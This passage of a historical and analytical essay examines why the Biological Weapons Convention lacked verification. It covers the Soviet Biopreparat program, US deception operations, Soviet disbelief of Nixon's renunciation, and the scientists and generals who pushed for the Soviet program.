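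American and Soviet diplomats then negotiated from the Soviet draft, and on 5 August 1971 they submitted identical texts. Bidgood and Revill cite a history of the treaty by Nicholas Sims, who describes the British draft as "gutted". That draft lost its explicit ban on use, as well as the research ban and the checks. Rogers thought a ban on possession would achieve the same purpose as a ban on use, and asked only for a sentence in the preamble about preventing use. A British provision on helping the victims of an attack also disappeared, but according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), it returned just before the negotiations ended.

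Britain was unhappy with the joint draft. It refused to sponsor it and within days was proposing changes with Canada, according to headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Washington was more enthusiastic. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, said in the Congressional Record that he was sure most senators shared his satisfaction. Both superpowers also cared more about their nuclear negotiations, which a long dispute over access to vaccine plants could have damaged.

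### Why biology is hard to inspect

Political scientists have since developed two theories that help explain the agencies' reluctance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider how easily outsiders can tell a weapon technology apart from civilian technology (distinguishability) and how deeply it is embedded in civilian industry (integration).

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI, applies the theory to missiles and biological weapons. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a satellite, but a fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, can serve a brewery as well as a weapons program. The plant around it may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

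Either problem alone might be manageable. If outsiders can recognise a weapon from a distance, they don't need to enter the factory, however many trade secrets it holds. If they can't, but the army keeps the weapon in separate buildings, inspectors can go in without learning much about civilian industry. Biology presents both problems, because inspectors have to go inside to learn anything and may then see a great deal that the owner has legitimate reasons to hide.

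Vaynman and Andrew Coe explain why this can prevent an agreement even when both governments want one. Each needs enough access to catch the other cheating, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the other could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree on verification, even if neither plans to cheat.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty, or how much spying, a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides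 had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Two facts about the United States help explain Kissinger's comment that inspections would be intrusive "to us as well". Its large pharmaceutical industry had secrets to protect. Nixon's secret directive also allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs when defence required it, so a Soviet inspector at an American laboratory might have seen lawful work that looked like a violation.

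The theories do not show that inspecting biology is impossible. The chemical industry also uses a lot of dual-use equipment, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has compulsory declarations and inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that an effective BWC would need similar ones. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for in one respect, because an army needs much larger quantities of them. But governments also negotiated the chemical treaty's final terms after the Cold War, when they were more willing to let inspectors in. Because of the technology involved, inspections could expose secrets, and whether governments would accept that depended on politics.

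### What inspectors would have faced

Biopreparat shows how far a state could exploit the overlap between weapons and civilian industry. The Soviet Union had a large microbiology industry that made medicines, dietary supplements and protein. According to Zilinskas, this industry provided Biopreparat's "legend", the Soviet term for a cover story. On paper Biopreparat was a civilian organisation, but it reported to the Fifteenth Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which itself used a post office box number as a cover name. The General Staff had created the directorate to run the new program and put General Yefim Smirnov, the head of the old program, in charge.

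Biopreparat ran the civilian part of the program, while the army kept its own institutes. The research had two branches, code-named Ferment (weapons against people) and Ekology (weapons against animals and crops). Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences and organisations under the ministries of health and agriculture also took part. Leitenberg's figure of 40 to 50 facilities covers the whole program. Published estimates put the workforce in the tens of thousands, but they rest largely on the recollections of former staff.

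Much of the civilian work was genuine. Soviet institutes had long studied attack and defence together, and military scientists had developed vaccines that protected millions of farm animals. Inspectors who asked why an institute was handling dangerous germs could therefore have received a true answer that left out its research on attack.

The secrecy was nearly as strict inside the government. Officials who needed to know about the new program received a special "F clearance", which very few people had between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas writes that the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because international law was about to forbid it. Probably only a few members of the General Staff knew about it.

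He cites interviews about Soviet strategy that a team led by the American researcher John Hines conducted with former senior Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes of results, although Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, had already defected and described the program to British and American intelligence. The omission may partly reflect the questions, since about 90 percent of the material concerned nuclear weapons. Still, it suggests that even a spy in the Soviet high command might have learned nothing about germ weapons.

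The date of Biopreparat's founding is uncertain. Zilinskas dates the secret edict that ordered its creation to 1971, but he also quotes the current director of one of the academy institutes involved, who lists three decrees behind the "biosecurity" work, the first from 1973. The civilian biotechnology edict followed in 1974. These dates may mark the separate steps of ordering the organisation's creation, assigning its work and constructing its cover. Whether the founding dates from 1971 or 1973, Soviet leaders had good reason to expect a treaty without inspectors. The British draft had never included routine inspections, and by 1973 Moscow had signed a treaty without them.

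Routine visits to sites the Soviet government chose to declare would probably have found little. Inspectors would have needed the right to visit undeclared and military sites at short notice, with enough time to question staff and examine records, to uncover the program. This is the most intrusive kind of inspection, so a state with military secrets is least likely to accept it.

### Later attempts to add checks

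The best opportunity for such access came when the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted the violation, Russia promised in a joint statement with the United States and Britain to let their experts into its biological facilities. According to Zilinskas, Russia did not keep that promise for its military institutes, which were still closed when he wrote in 2016.

The treaty's members also tried to add checks that would apply to all of them. They set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement, "including possible verification measures". The talks failed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The worry about secrets was much the same as the one Kissinger had described thirty years earlier, even though the Soviet Union's cheating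 was now widely known.

The BWC therefore still relies on annual data exchanges, consultations and complaints to the Security Council. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but that doesn't help against a weapon nobody has used. In 2022 the members created a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Early in 2025 Dando and Whitby judged that a rapid strengthening was unlikely. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, by December 2025 the group had held seven sessions and produced only draft reports, which recommended setting up another group, this one on compliance and verification. The members scheduled four meetings for 2026. In August 2026 Daley said the treaty still had no standing verification system.

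The newest proposal came from President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" and lead other countries in using it to enforce the treaty. The proposal included few details. The *Georgetown* article outlines one way it could work, with AI software comparing countries' annual reports with public information such as budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. A sudden change in an institute's purchases or a sharp fall in its publications might prompt a closer look. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask the country for an explanation.

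This would avoid letting foreigners into laboratories, but it would depend on what countries disclose. In 2025, 113 members submitted annual reports, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. Software that used only public data would have the most information on the most open countries, so those countries might be questioned most often. Daley argues that better analysis also extracts more secrets from innocent data, which gives governments a reason to provide less. That argument is about AI treaties, but it probably applies here too.

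Such a system probably would not have exposed Biopreparat. It might have flagged Soviet biologists who stopped publishing, but the drive to build up civilian biotechnology would have explained much of the new money and equipment. A government could also feed the software false information. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) warns that hostile actors could modify the same algorithms to undermine both the treaty and the system monitoring it. Epstein raised a similar worry earlier about missile signals. The *Georgetown* article recommends a one-year voluntary trial in which the software would only produce leads for people to follow up, and it accepts that software cannot create powers the treaty lacks.

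### Whether an unchecked promise gave Moscow its advantage

The critics are right that Washington could not tell what biological weapons it was asking Moscow to give up. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". But the United States had run its own biological weapons program since 1943 and this had not helped it find Soviet weapons. There is no obvious reason why keeping its own weapons longer would have.

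The critics are also right that Soviet leaders would cheat, but the program and the habit of hiding it were much older than the treaty. The Soviet army set up a small germ warfare laboratory in Moscow in the mid-1920s, and a secret decree of 1928 ordered a full program. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. According to Zilinskas, the civilian leaders thought this a serious indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. After the Second World War the defence ministry turned an infantry school in Sverdlovsk into a site for developing and producing biological agents, which it said was for military hygiene research. Staff began work there in 1949.

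None of this broke a treaty, because the Geneva Protocol did not ban possession, but it does show that the Soviet Union was building germ weapons behind cover stories twenty years before Nixon gave up the American ones. A critic can fairly answer that the program became enormous only after 1971. For that growth to show that the Soviet Union took advantage of the treaty, its leaders must have expanded the program because the United States had disarmed or because the treaty lacked inspectors. Their reasons for approving the expansion are a separate question.

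The claim that Nixon threw away a bargaining chip is harder to test, because nobody tried to use it. He could have offered to destroy the American stockpile only in return for inspections. Soviet leaders did not reject every inspection on principle, since Khrushchev offered in 1963 to allow three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. But those visits would have revealed far less than free access to military laboratories, and even in 1992 a much weaker Russia, which had already admitted to the secret program, kept its military institutes closed. It's hard to see why Moscow would have opened its laboratories in exchange for the destruction of a small stockpile that Nixon's own officials considered nearly useless, and the American agencies did not want Soviet inspectors either.

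The unverified treaty helped the Soviet Union in some ways, because it let the government appear to comply while preparing weapons its enemies did not expect. But the secret weapons had no deterrent value, since a government cannot threaten to use weapons it denies having. The treaty also made the weapons factories illegal, which gave other governments more to accuse the Soviet Union of when the program came to light.

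The critics' general rule is that a state should not restrain itself until it can check its rival. For germ weapons, this would have meant keeping a weapon with little military use while waiting for inspections that still do not exist more than fifty years later. The rule makes more sense for weapons a country might need, because a rival's cheating could then leave it at a disadvantage. The Joint Chiefs seem to have reasoned this way in 1969. They agreed to limit germ weapons work to defensive research even though nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. But they held on to chemical weapons, which they thought the country needed to deter a Soviet gas attack.

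## The view that Moscow cheated because it disbelieved Washington

If Soviet officials thought the United States had hidden its germ weapons instead of giving them up, they would have seen their own program as a response to a secret American one, not as a way to exploit American restraint. On this view, the Soviet Union broke the treaty because Washington had failed to convince it that the American weapons were gone. The remedy would then be better proof, rather than keeping the weapons.

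The explanation works only if the people who approved the Soviet expansion, some time between 1969 and the end of 1971, disbelieved Nixon at the time. Many people in the program did disbelieve him, but most of the evidence comes from scientists who had no part in the decision, or from later years.

### What people in the program believed

Soviet officials had worried about American germ weapons long before Nixon gave them up. Zilinskas reports that some former weapons scientists credited the writings of Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime program, with persuading Moscow to strengthen its own program in the 1950s. He also quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, on a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967. According to Garthoff, the decree reviewed evidence of a large and successful American chemical and biological warfare program and called for matching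 Soviet preparations. Garthoff found a reference to the decree in the index of a closed archive but could not obtain the text.

The United States had a biological weapons program in 1967, so the decree shows Soviet leaders reacting to American weapons rather than doubting an American promise. But to believe Nixon's announcement, they had to reverse an official judgment only two years old.

The best evidence for the years after the announcement comes from the program's own staff. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists, all of whom had to attend KGB briefings. The officers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were slanted and crudely appealed to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed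 the briefings, because their news came from the state press and their secret information from the intelligence services. The briefings show how the state justified the work to people already doing it, but the program may have started for other reasons.

The best-known person from the Soviet program who disbelieved Washington is Kanatjan Alibekov, who shortened his name to Ken Alibek after defecting to the United States in 1992. He had been the first director of a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was ready to make anthrax bombs in wartime. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the American renunciation was a hoax. He also cited "the biggest American arms buildup our generation had seen" and found it easy to believe that the West would attack when the Soviet Union was weak.

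*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999) describes the atmosphere at Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, where Alibek became first deputy chief in 1988. A car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite the building. KGB guards watched the passengers look at the fence and drive away, and the staff talked about it for days. Alibek's account helps explain why capable people kept working on the program, but it cannot explain why the program expanded, because he was about nineteen when Nixon made his announcement and joined Biopreparat in about 1975.

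In an interview that Bidgood and Revill quote, Sergei Rogov said that, because of the Cold War mentality, the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". Rogov, the director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada, was a civilian expert looking back, and the quoted remark does not refer to any particular meeting or document. If he was right, better American evidence would not have removed the Soviet military's doubts.

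Officials who thought the renunciation was a sham also had to explain why the Americans were closing their weapons laboratories. According to Zilinskas, they believed the United States had closed or converted the laboratories but given the forbidden projects to universities and to biotechnology and chemical companies. He says the Russian government still uses this theory, and Bidgood and Revill cite a 2023 article by Russian scholars who maintain that American weapons research continued after 1969.

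The theory is hard to disprove by looking at the old sites, because they would be empty if it were true. But a hidden program would still need staff and buildings, and Leitenberg says Soviet intelligence was never able to find one in the United States between 1971 and 1992.

### Grounds for suspicion

The theory was false, but American history made it somewhat plausible. The first director of the American germ weapons program, George Merck, was the president of a pharmaceutical company. In 1944 the government built a plant at Vigo, Indiana, that could fill at least a million anthrax bombs a month. The war ended before the plant began making weapons, and the government leased and then sold it to another drug company, Pfizer, which made animal feed and veterinary antibiotics there. The more modern plant at Pine Bluff started production in 1954. A suspicious Soviet analyst could have pointed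 out that the United States had once before handed a germ weapons plant to a private company and later built a better one.

The New York Review article also describes American plans in the 1950s to attack Soviet cities with anthrax. To work out how many bombs this would take, testers secretly released harmless aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg, which they had chosen for their resemblance to Soviet cities.

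Soviet propaganda also encouraged suspicion. From 1949 the Soviet government accused the United States of using germ weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg says all the accusations were fabrications. The officials who invented them would have known they were false, but a young scientist who had grown up hearing them had reason to doubt Nixon.

Nixon's secret order allowed research into offensive techniques for defensive purposes, so some American defensive work was bound to look suspicious later too. In 2001 American reporters revealed that government agencies had secretly rebuilt part of a Soviet germ bomblet, set up a simulated weapons plant and tried to recreate a strain of anthrax that might defeat the Russian vaccine. The New York Review article warned that such leaks could help other governments argue for forbidden work of their own. These projects came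 too late to influence the Soviet decision, but they may help explain why the theory has lasted in Russia.

### What Washington did to be believed

The New York Review article lists what the American government had to destroy: about 10,000 gallons of liquid incapacitating agents, half a ton of dried anthrax and tularemia bacteria, some 80 tons of crop-killing fungi, and about 100,000 munitions, some of which held only harmless substitutes. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. Bidgood and Revill quote Leitenberg and Zilinskas's conclusion that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers "unquestionably" had access to this information and followed it.

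The Soviet government therefore knew about the destruction. But the army had kept its stocks small because Pine Bluff could quickly make more, so they had never been the main source of American strength in germ weapons. A Soviet planner would have worried less about the bombs than about the ability to replace them. Converting Pine Bluff to civilian use removed one plant but did not rule out the existence of another.

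The government also published more about its research. This can reassure a rival, but an account of past weapons work did not prove that the work had stopped, and it could help someone continue it elsewhere. Leitenberg criticises the Defense Department for carelessly releasing, in 1962 and 1972, technical details of germ bomblets that Soviet designers apparently copied. FAS, summarising his history with Zilinskas, gives the example of the Soviet Gshch-304 bomblet, which closely resembled an American one whose design the government had declassified.

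Washington's most direct attempt to persuade Moscow was the August 1972 tour, which Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, dismissed as superficial. Nicholas Wade, who covered Petrovsky's press conference for *Science*, wondered whether the Russians suspected that offensive research was continuing.

The complaint is hard to assess. The conversion had barely started, so Petrovsky could fairly say that he had learned little. But his ministry had facilities in the Soviet weapons program, though he may not have known what they were for. A Soviet minister also had little to gain by announcing that the Americans had kept their word.

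Washington does not seem to have prepared Moscow privately for Nixon's announcement, and Bidgood and Revill find no sign that the two governments discussed it beforehand. They contrast this with September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Mikhail Gorbachev on planned cuts in nuclear weapons and then telephoned him before going on television. Gorbachev announced cuts of his own about a week later. But Bush and Gorbachev already got along well, and Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether their relationship, the private notice or the size of the cuts mattered most.

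The physical evidence also came late. Nixon made his promise in November 1969, but the destruction began only in July 1971, and Petrovsky visited more than a year after that. If Soviet leaders approved the expansion by the end of 1971, they had seen at most a few months of disarmament. For most of the time when they could have decided, they had only Nixon's word and their spies' reports.

### False reports from American agents

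The United States invented some of those reports. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception operation to mislead Soviet intelligence officers and defence scientists about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969, according to Leitenberg, they also used a double agent to send Moscow messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ weapons program. Other agencies did not know about these messages or supervise them. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the government stopped the messages by the middle of that year, up to a year and a half after they began.

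Accounts of the deception name two agents, Joseph Cassidy and Dmitri Polyakov. Cassidy, a US Army sergeant, dealt mainly with chemical weapons. The journalist David Wise tells his story in *Cassidy's Run: The Secret Spy War Over Nerve Gas*. In 1959 the FBI set Cassidy up as a possible recruit for a Soviet naval attaché, and he worked as a double agent for about two decades. He passed on false information meant to convince the Soviets that the US had a large chemical program and to draw their chemists into fruitless research.

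Polyakov, the agent linked to the false reports about germ weapons, was a Soviet military intelligence officer. Epstein accused him of deceiving Nixon on Moscow's behalf. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) gives nearly the opposite account, in which the Americans used Polyakov to deceive Moscow. Because he was a Soviet officer, his superiors may have trusted his reports more than anything Washington announced.

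Cassidy's reports exaggerated a chemical weapons program that the United States openly kept, so they did not contradict Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons and cannot explain why Soviet officials would disbelieve it. They may, however, have encouraged Moscow to make more chemical weapons. Zilinskas quotes Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, as saying that the Soviet Union could not concede superiority in chemical weapons to the United States and matched everything the Americans had. Danilevich was describing general policy and did not mention Cassidy.

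At a 2001 conference at Princeton, Garthoff said that the deception may have spurred the Soviets to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents, according to a newsletter report reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*. The report also suggests that the deception may have encouraged Moscow to violate the BWC by making it think the United States was secretly violating it too. The dates fit this second claim poorly, because the messages about germ weapons stopped by mid-1971 and the treaty did not open for signature until April 1972. The messages could not have reported violations of a treaty that nobody had signed, though they could have persuaded Soviet officials that Nixon was lying, and that belief might have lasted.

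In their history of the Soviet program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States". According to FAS, they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the book's more specific suggestion that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The article's own wording is stronger, stating that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

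Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he believed the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The two judgments are compatible if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union prepared to make but not whether it had a program.

Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception. Neither source is conclusive, because the papers begin fifteen years after the messages stopped and very few officials had clearance to know about the new program when it began. Still, the claim that the deception caused the expansion has even less support. Leitenberg and Garthoff establish that Americans sent the false reports, but the idea that Soviet leaders read, believed and acted on them is an inference based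 mainly on the timing.

Rogov's remark also makes it harder to blame the deception. If the Soviet military would have rejected any American proof, the false reports only confirmed what it already thought. They could have mattered only to officials who might otherwise have changed their minds.

### Mirror imaging

Soviet officials may have found a hidden American program easy to imagine because they had one themselves. The program they suspected, with secret projects in universities and drug companies, looked a lot like their own Biopreparat. Analysts call it "mirror imaging" when people wrongly assume that a rival thinks and acts as they would.

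Mirror imaging could also have weakened the best evidence that the Americans were honest, which was that Soviet spies never found a hidden program. Soviet officials who knew that the CIA had missed dozens of their facilities had reason to think that their own spies could miss American ones.

American analysts made a related mistake about Soviet missiles. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical study by Garthoff, recounts that in 1966 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976. It had 1,601. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a force that could deter an attack, even if it was smaller than the American one. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack and had chosen to build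 more than 1,000 missiles.

The American analysts underestimated the Soviet threat because they expected Moscow to share their theory of deterrence. Soviet officials would have made a similar mistake, overestimating the American threat, if they expected Washington to conceal as much as they did.

For the Soviet leaders, however, mirror imaging is only a hypothesis, because the records of their decisions remain closed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the Americans had stopped, so the leaders' disbelief may not have been sincere.

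### How little the destruction could prove

Even a fair-minded sceptic might have learned little from watching the United States destroy its weapons. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any Soviet document.

Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the American renunciation is real and an 80% chance that it is a sham. If it is real, the analyst thinks it 95% likely that the United States will visibly destroy its known stocks. If it is a sham, the analyst still thinks this 70% likely, because a government with a hidden program could give up its known stocks as cover.

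In 1,000 such situations, the renunciation would be real in 200, and the analyst would see destruction in 190 of those. It would be a sham in the other 800, and the analyst would see destruction in 560 of those. The renunciation is real in 190 of the 750 situations with visible destruction, so seeing destruction should raise the analyst's estimate that it is real from 20% to only about 25%.

A double agent then reports that the weapons work is continuing. Suppose the analyst thinks such a report is five times as likely if the renunciation is a sham, appearing in, say, 10% of the honest situations and 50% of the dishonest ones. That leaves 19 honest situations and 280 dishonest ones, so the chance that the renunciation is real falls to about 6%.

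The same calculation is shorter in odds. The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, that the renunciation is real. Seeing the destruction multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.36, raising them to 0.34. The false report then divides them by 5, lowering them to about 0.07.

The false report lowers the analyst's confidence much more than the destruction raises it. Making up for the report would take six more demonstrations, each as persuasive as the first. Even that assumes each one is independent evidence, which is doubtful, since a government willing to stage one demonstration would probably stage the others too. A more trusting analyst who began at 50% would rise to about 58% after the destruction and still fall to about 21% after the report.

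The order of events affects what the analyst believes when the decision is made, though not the final figure. The real American messages stopped at about the time the destruction began. An analyst who initially put the chance of an honest renunciation at 20% and had received only the false report would have lowered it to about 5%.

The destruction proves little because a cheat would still have a 70% chance of destroying a known site. The rival is already watching that site, so destroying it is almost as useful to a cheat as to an honest government. It reveals very little about places the rival doesn't know about. Rogov's view amounts to raising the 70% to 95%. Destruction would then be equally likely from a cheat and an honest government, and the analyst would learn nothing from it.

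To raise this analyst's estimate that the United States was honest from 20% to 50% in one step, Washington would have had to do something that an honest government was four times as likely to do as a cheating one. Petrovsky's tour was much weaker evidence than that, because the Americans chose which buildings he saw. Letting Soviet visitors choose laboratories at short notice, including ones in universities and drug companies, would have been a better test. A government with a hidden program would have been much less willing to allow this than an honest one, but American agencies did not want Soviet inspectors even in laboratories where there was nothing to hide.

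## The view that Soviet scientists and generals wanted the program anyway

Stronger proof that the United States had disarmed could have changed Soviet policy only if that policy was based on fear of American germ weapons. On the fourth view, that fear was mainly a way to win support for the program. Warning that the Americans might get ahead helped Soviet biologists who wanted money for a science that their own government had nearly ruined, and a general who wanted to save a weapons program that many of his colleagues thought useless.

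Zilinskas gives the fullest account of how this may have happened. He also calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's announcement an important influence, but he leaves it out of the six factors he lists at the end of his study. He mentions American germ weapons in that list only as something the biologists claimed to be responding to.

### Ovchinnikov's offer

By the late 1960s the Soviet program was achieving little. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, told Zilinskas that the military command had considered closing it. One cause was the weakness of Soviet biology. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used doctored data to persuade Stalin that he could double or triple crop yields, and the government suppressed genetics in favour of his theories. According to Alibek and Handelman, biologists who disagreed faced public humiliation or prison camps. Lysenko lost his protection when Nikita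 Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, but his followers kept senior posts, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

Western biologists were meanwhile learning to cut up DNA, the molecule that carries genetic information, and to join the pieces in new combinations. Aleksandr Baev, a Soviet bioscientist, later recalled that a November 1969 paper on isolating a group of bacterial genes had caught his attention, as had the news that the US Congress had granted $10 million for genetics in the 1971 budget. Both concerned open research, and Baev began preparing to do similar work.

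His colleague Yuri Ovchinnikov was in a better position to get the money. Ovchinnikov was a chemist who had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. Only the state funded Soviet science, so he needed to offer its leaders something they wanted. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. Another version, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in 1984, contrasts vaccines with a virus.

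The defector Vladimir Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov made his offer in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and was repeating what friends in the Academy had told him. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons program in secret cities. He argued that new techniques could solve the scientific problems of germ warfare, that this was vital to national defence, and that it would require large resources for a long time. Slides from the University of Maryland's CISSM (2013), which present Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, date the memorandum to 1971 and name four scientists behind it, including Ovchinnikov and Baev. The slides describe their motive as "parochial", a competition for resources to do molecular genetics.

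In 1985 Ovchinnikov gave the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg a more respectable version. According to Lederberg's notes, Ovchinnikov said he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology because of its value for medicine and agriculture. The notes support the claims that he had access to Brezhnev and wanted to rescue biology. But they cannot show which argument persuaded Brezhnev, because Ovchinnikov could hardly have mentioned weapons to an American.

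If Pasechnik's date is right, Ovchinnikov was promising a technology that barely existed. The first experiments to join DNA from different sources were published in 1972. Ovchinnikov could not have had evidence of an American weapon made this way, and Zilinskas thinks he argued that the Defense Department would probably try to make one. Nixon could do little to answer that argument, because destroying the anthrax at Pine Bluff did not show what American scientists might do with a new technique ten years later.

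### Smirnov's problem

Ovchinnikov also needed support in the army, and he found it in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had organised the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War. Smirnov had run the military's germ weapons program since the 1950s, and Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

In the late 1960s a group in the defence ministry wanted to be rid of the program. They complained that it was not "solving problems" and thought that the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Alibek and Handelman add that the generals preferred explosive weapons to germs that nobody could see. Nixon's advisers were raising similar objections in Washington. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened Smirnov's opponents, since the United States had concluded that germ weapons had little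 military use.

Smirnov therefore had a reason to discredit Nixon's announcement, whatever he privately thought of it. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably told other officers that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to companies and universities. The story had some basis in fact, because the old American program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. But nobody has produced a record of Smirnov telling it. Zilinskas infers it from Smirnov's interests and from what Soviet officials later claimed.

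American publications may have helped Smirnov too. In November 1970 *Military Review*, a journal of the US Army's staff college, ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of an American one. Zilinskas is sure that the article reached Smirnov. He also cites a complaint about American "genetic weapons" that two retired Soviet generals published in 1977, but it appeared several years too late to influence the decision.

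Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov an answer to the officers who thought germ weapons ineffective, because scientists could now promise bacteria that resisted antibiotics and viruses deadlier than those in nature. It may also have helped him persuade officers who relied on nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s the General Staff, the military's central planning body, thought the United States was ahead in strategic forces and would recover better from a nuclear war. Zilinskas reconstructs a possible argument that smallpox or plague could kill many of the Americans who survived a nuclear attack. He based this partly on the guesses of former weapons scientists, none of whom had clearance to see the war plans.

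### From the proposal to the edict

The Soviet system made it easy for a few determined people to get such a program approved. Andrian Danilevich, the Soviet strategist, told John Hines's team of interviewers that Brezhnev showed little interest in military matters, left them to the defence minister, and trembled in exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst and another former insider, said that the General Staff defined the threats the country faced and that the Politburo did not seriously challenge it. The officers who asked for weapons therefore belonged to the organisation that judged how badly the country needed them.

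Brezhnev was interested in science and admired leading academicians. Alibek and Handelman report that Ovchinnikov gave him and his aides private lectures on genetics. Once officials learned that Brezhnev favoured something, they told each other that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions. Brezhnev could therefore start a huge weapons program because biology impressed him, and leave others to decide what the weapons were for.

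The secret edict of 1971 followed. The civilian edict of 1974 extended the new biology beyond the military, which gave Ovchinnikov much of what he had originally wanted.

Zilinskas argues that the Politburo delegated the decision to the General Staff, but later writes that the Politburo itself decided. Leitenberg attributes the decision to the Central Committee under Brezhnev. Most likely the party leaders formally approved what officers and scientists had recommended. If so, the beliefs of Smirnov and a few colleagues mattered more than those of most of the leaders who approved it.

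This view also overstates the generals' desire for the program. According to CISSM, the defence ministry was "not enthused" by the decision and partly continued with its older methods of breeding germs. All the agents the Soviet Union stockpiled were of the older kind, and the genetically modified ones were tested and ready only by 1990. This suggests the initiative came from the scientists and Smirnov's directorate rather than from commanders who felt they lacked a weapon.

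Other countries' programs began in similar ways. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus point to influential scientists who promoted germ weapons in Canada, Britain, Japan, South Africa and the United States, usually with only vague ideas of their military use. Some programs were given a military justification only after they had started. During the Second World War, American officials accepted poor intelligence about German germ weapons to justify a program that their scientific advisers already favoured. Cross and Carus conclude that internal politics, bureaucracy and perceptions of threat were the main causes of the few large military programs, including the Soviet one. Their comparison makes the fourth view more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the third, because they count fear of rivals among the causes.

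The production plants are harder to explain by scientific ambition. Ovchinnikov did not need factories that could make thousands of tons of agent to revive Soviet genetics. Smirnov might have wanted them, and so might the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production. CISSM reasons that the commission must have had a role in the decision, but Zilinskas thinks the commission became crucial only once the program existed.

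### China and American technology

People who favour the internal explanation do not rule out foreign influences. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet planners worried about defending a 4,300-kilometre frontier against a country with a far larger population. Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the target of the germ weapons, though again they were guessing.

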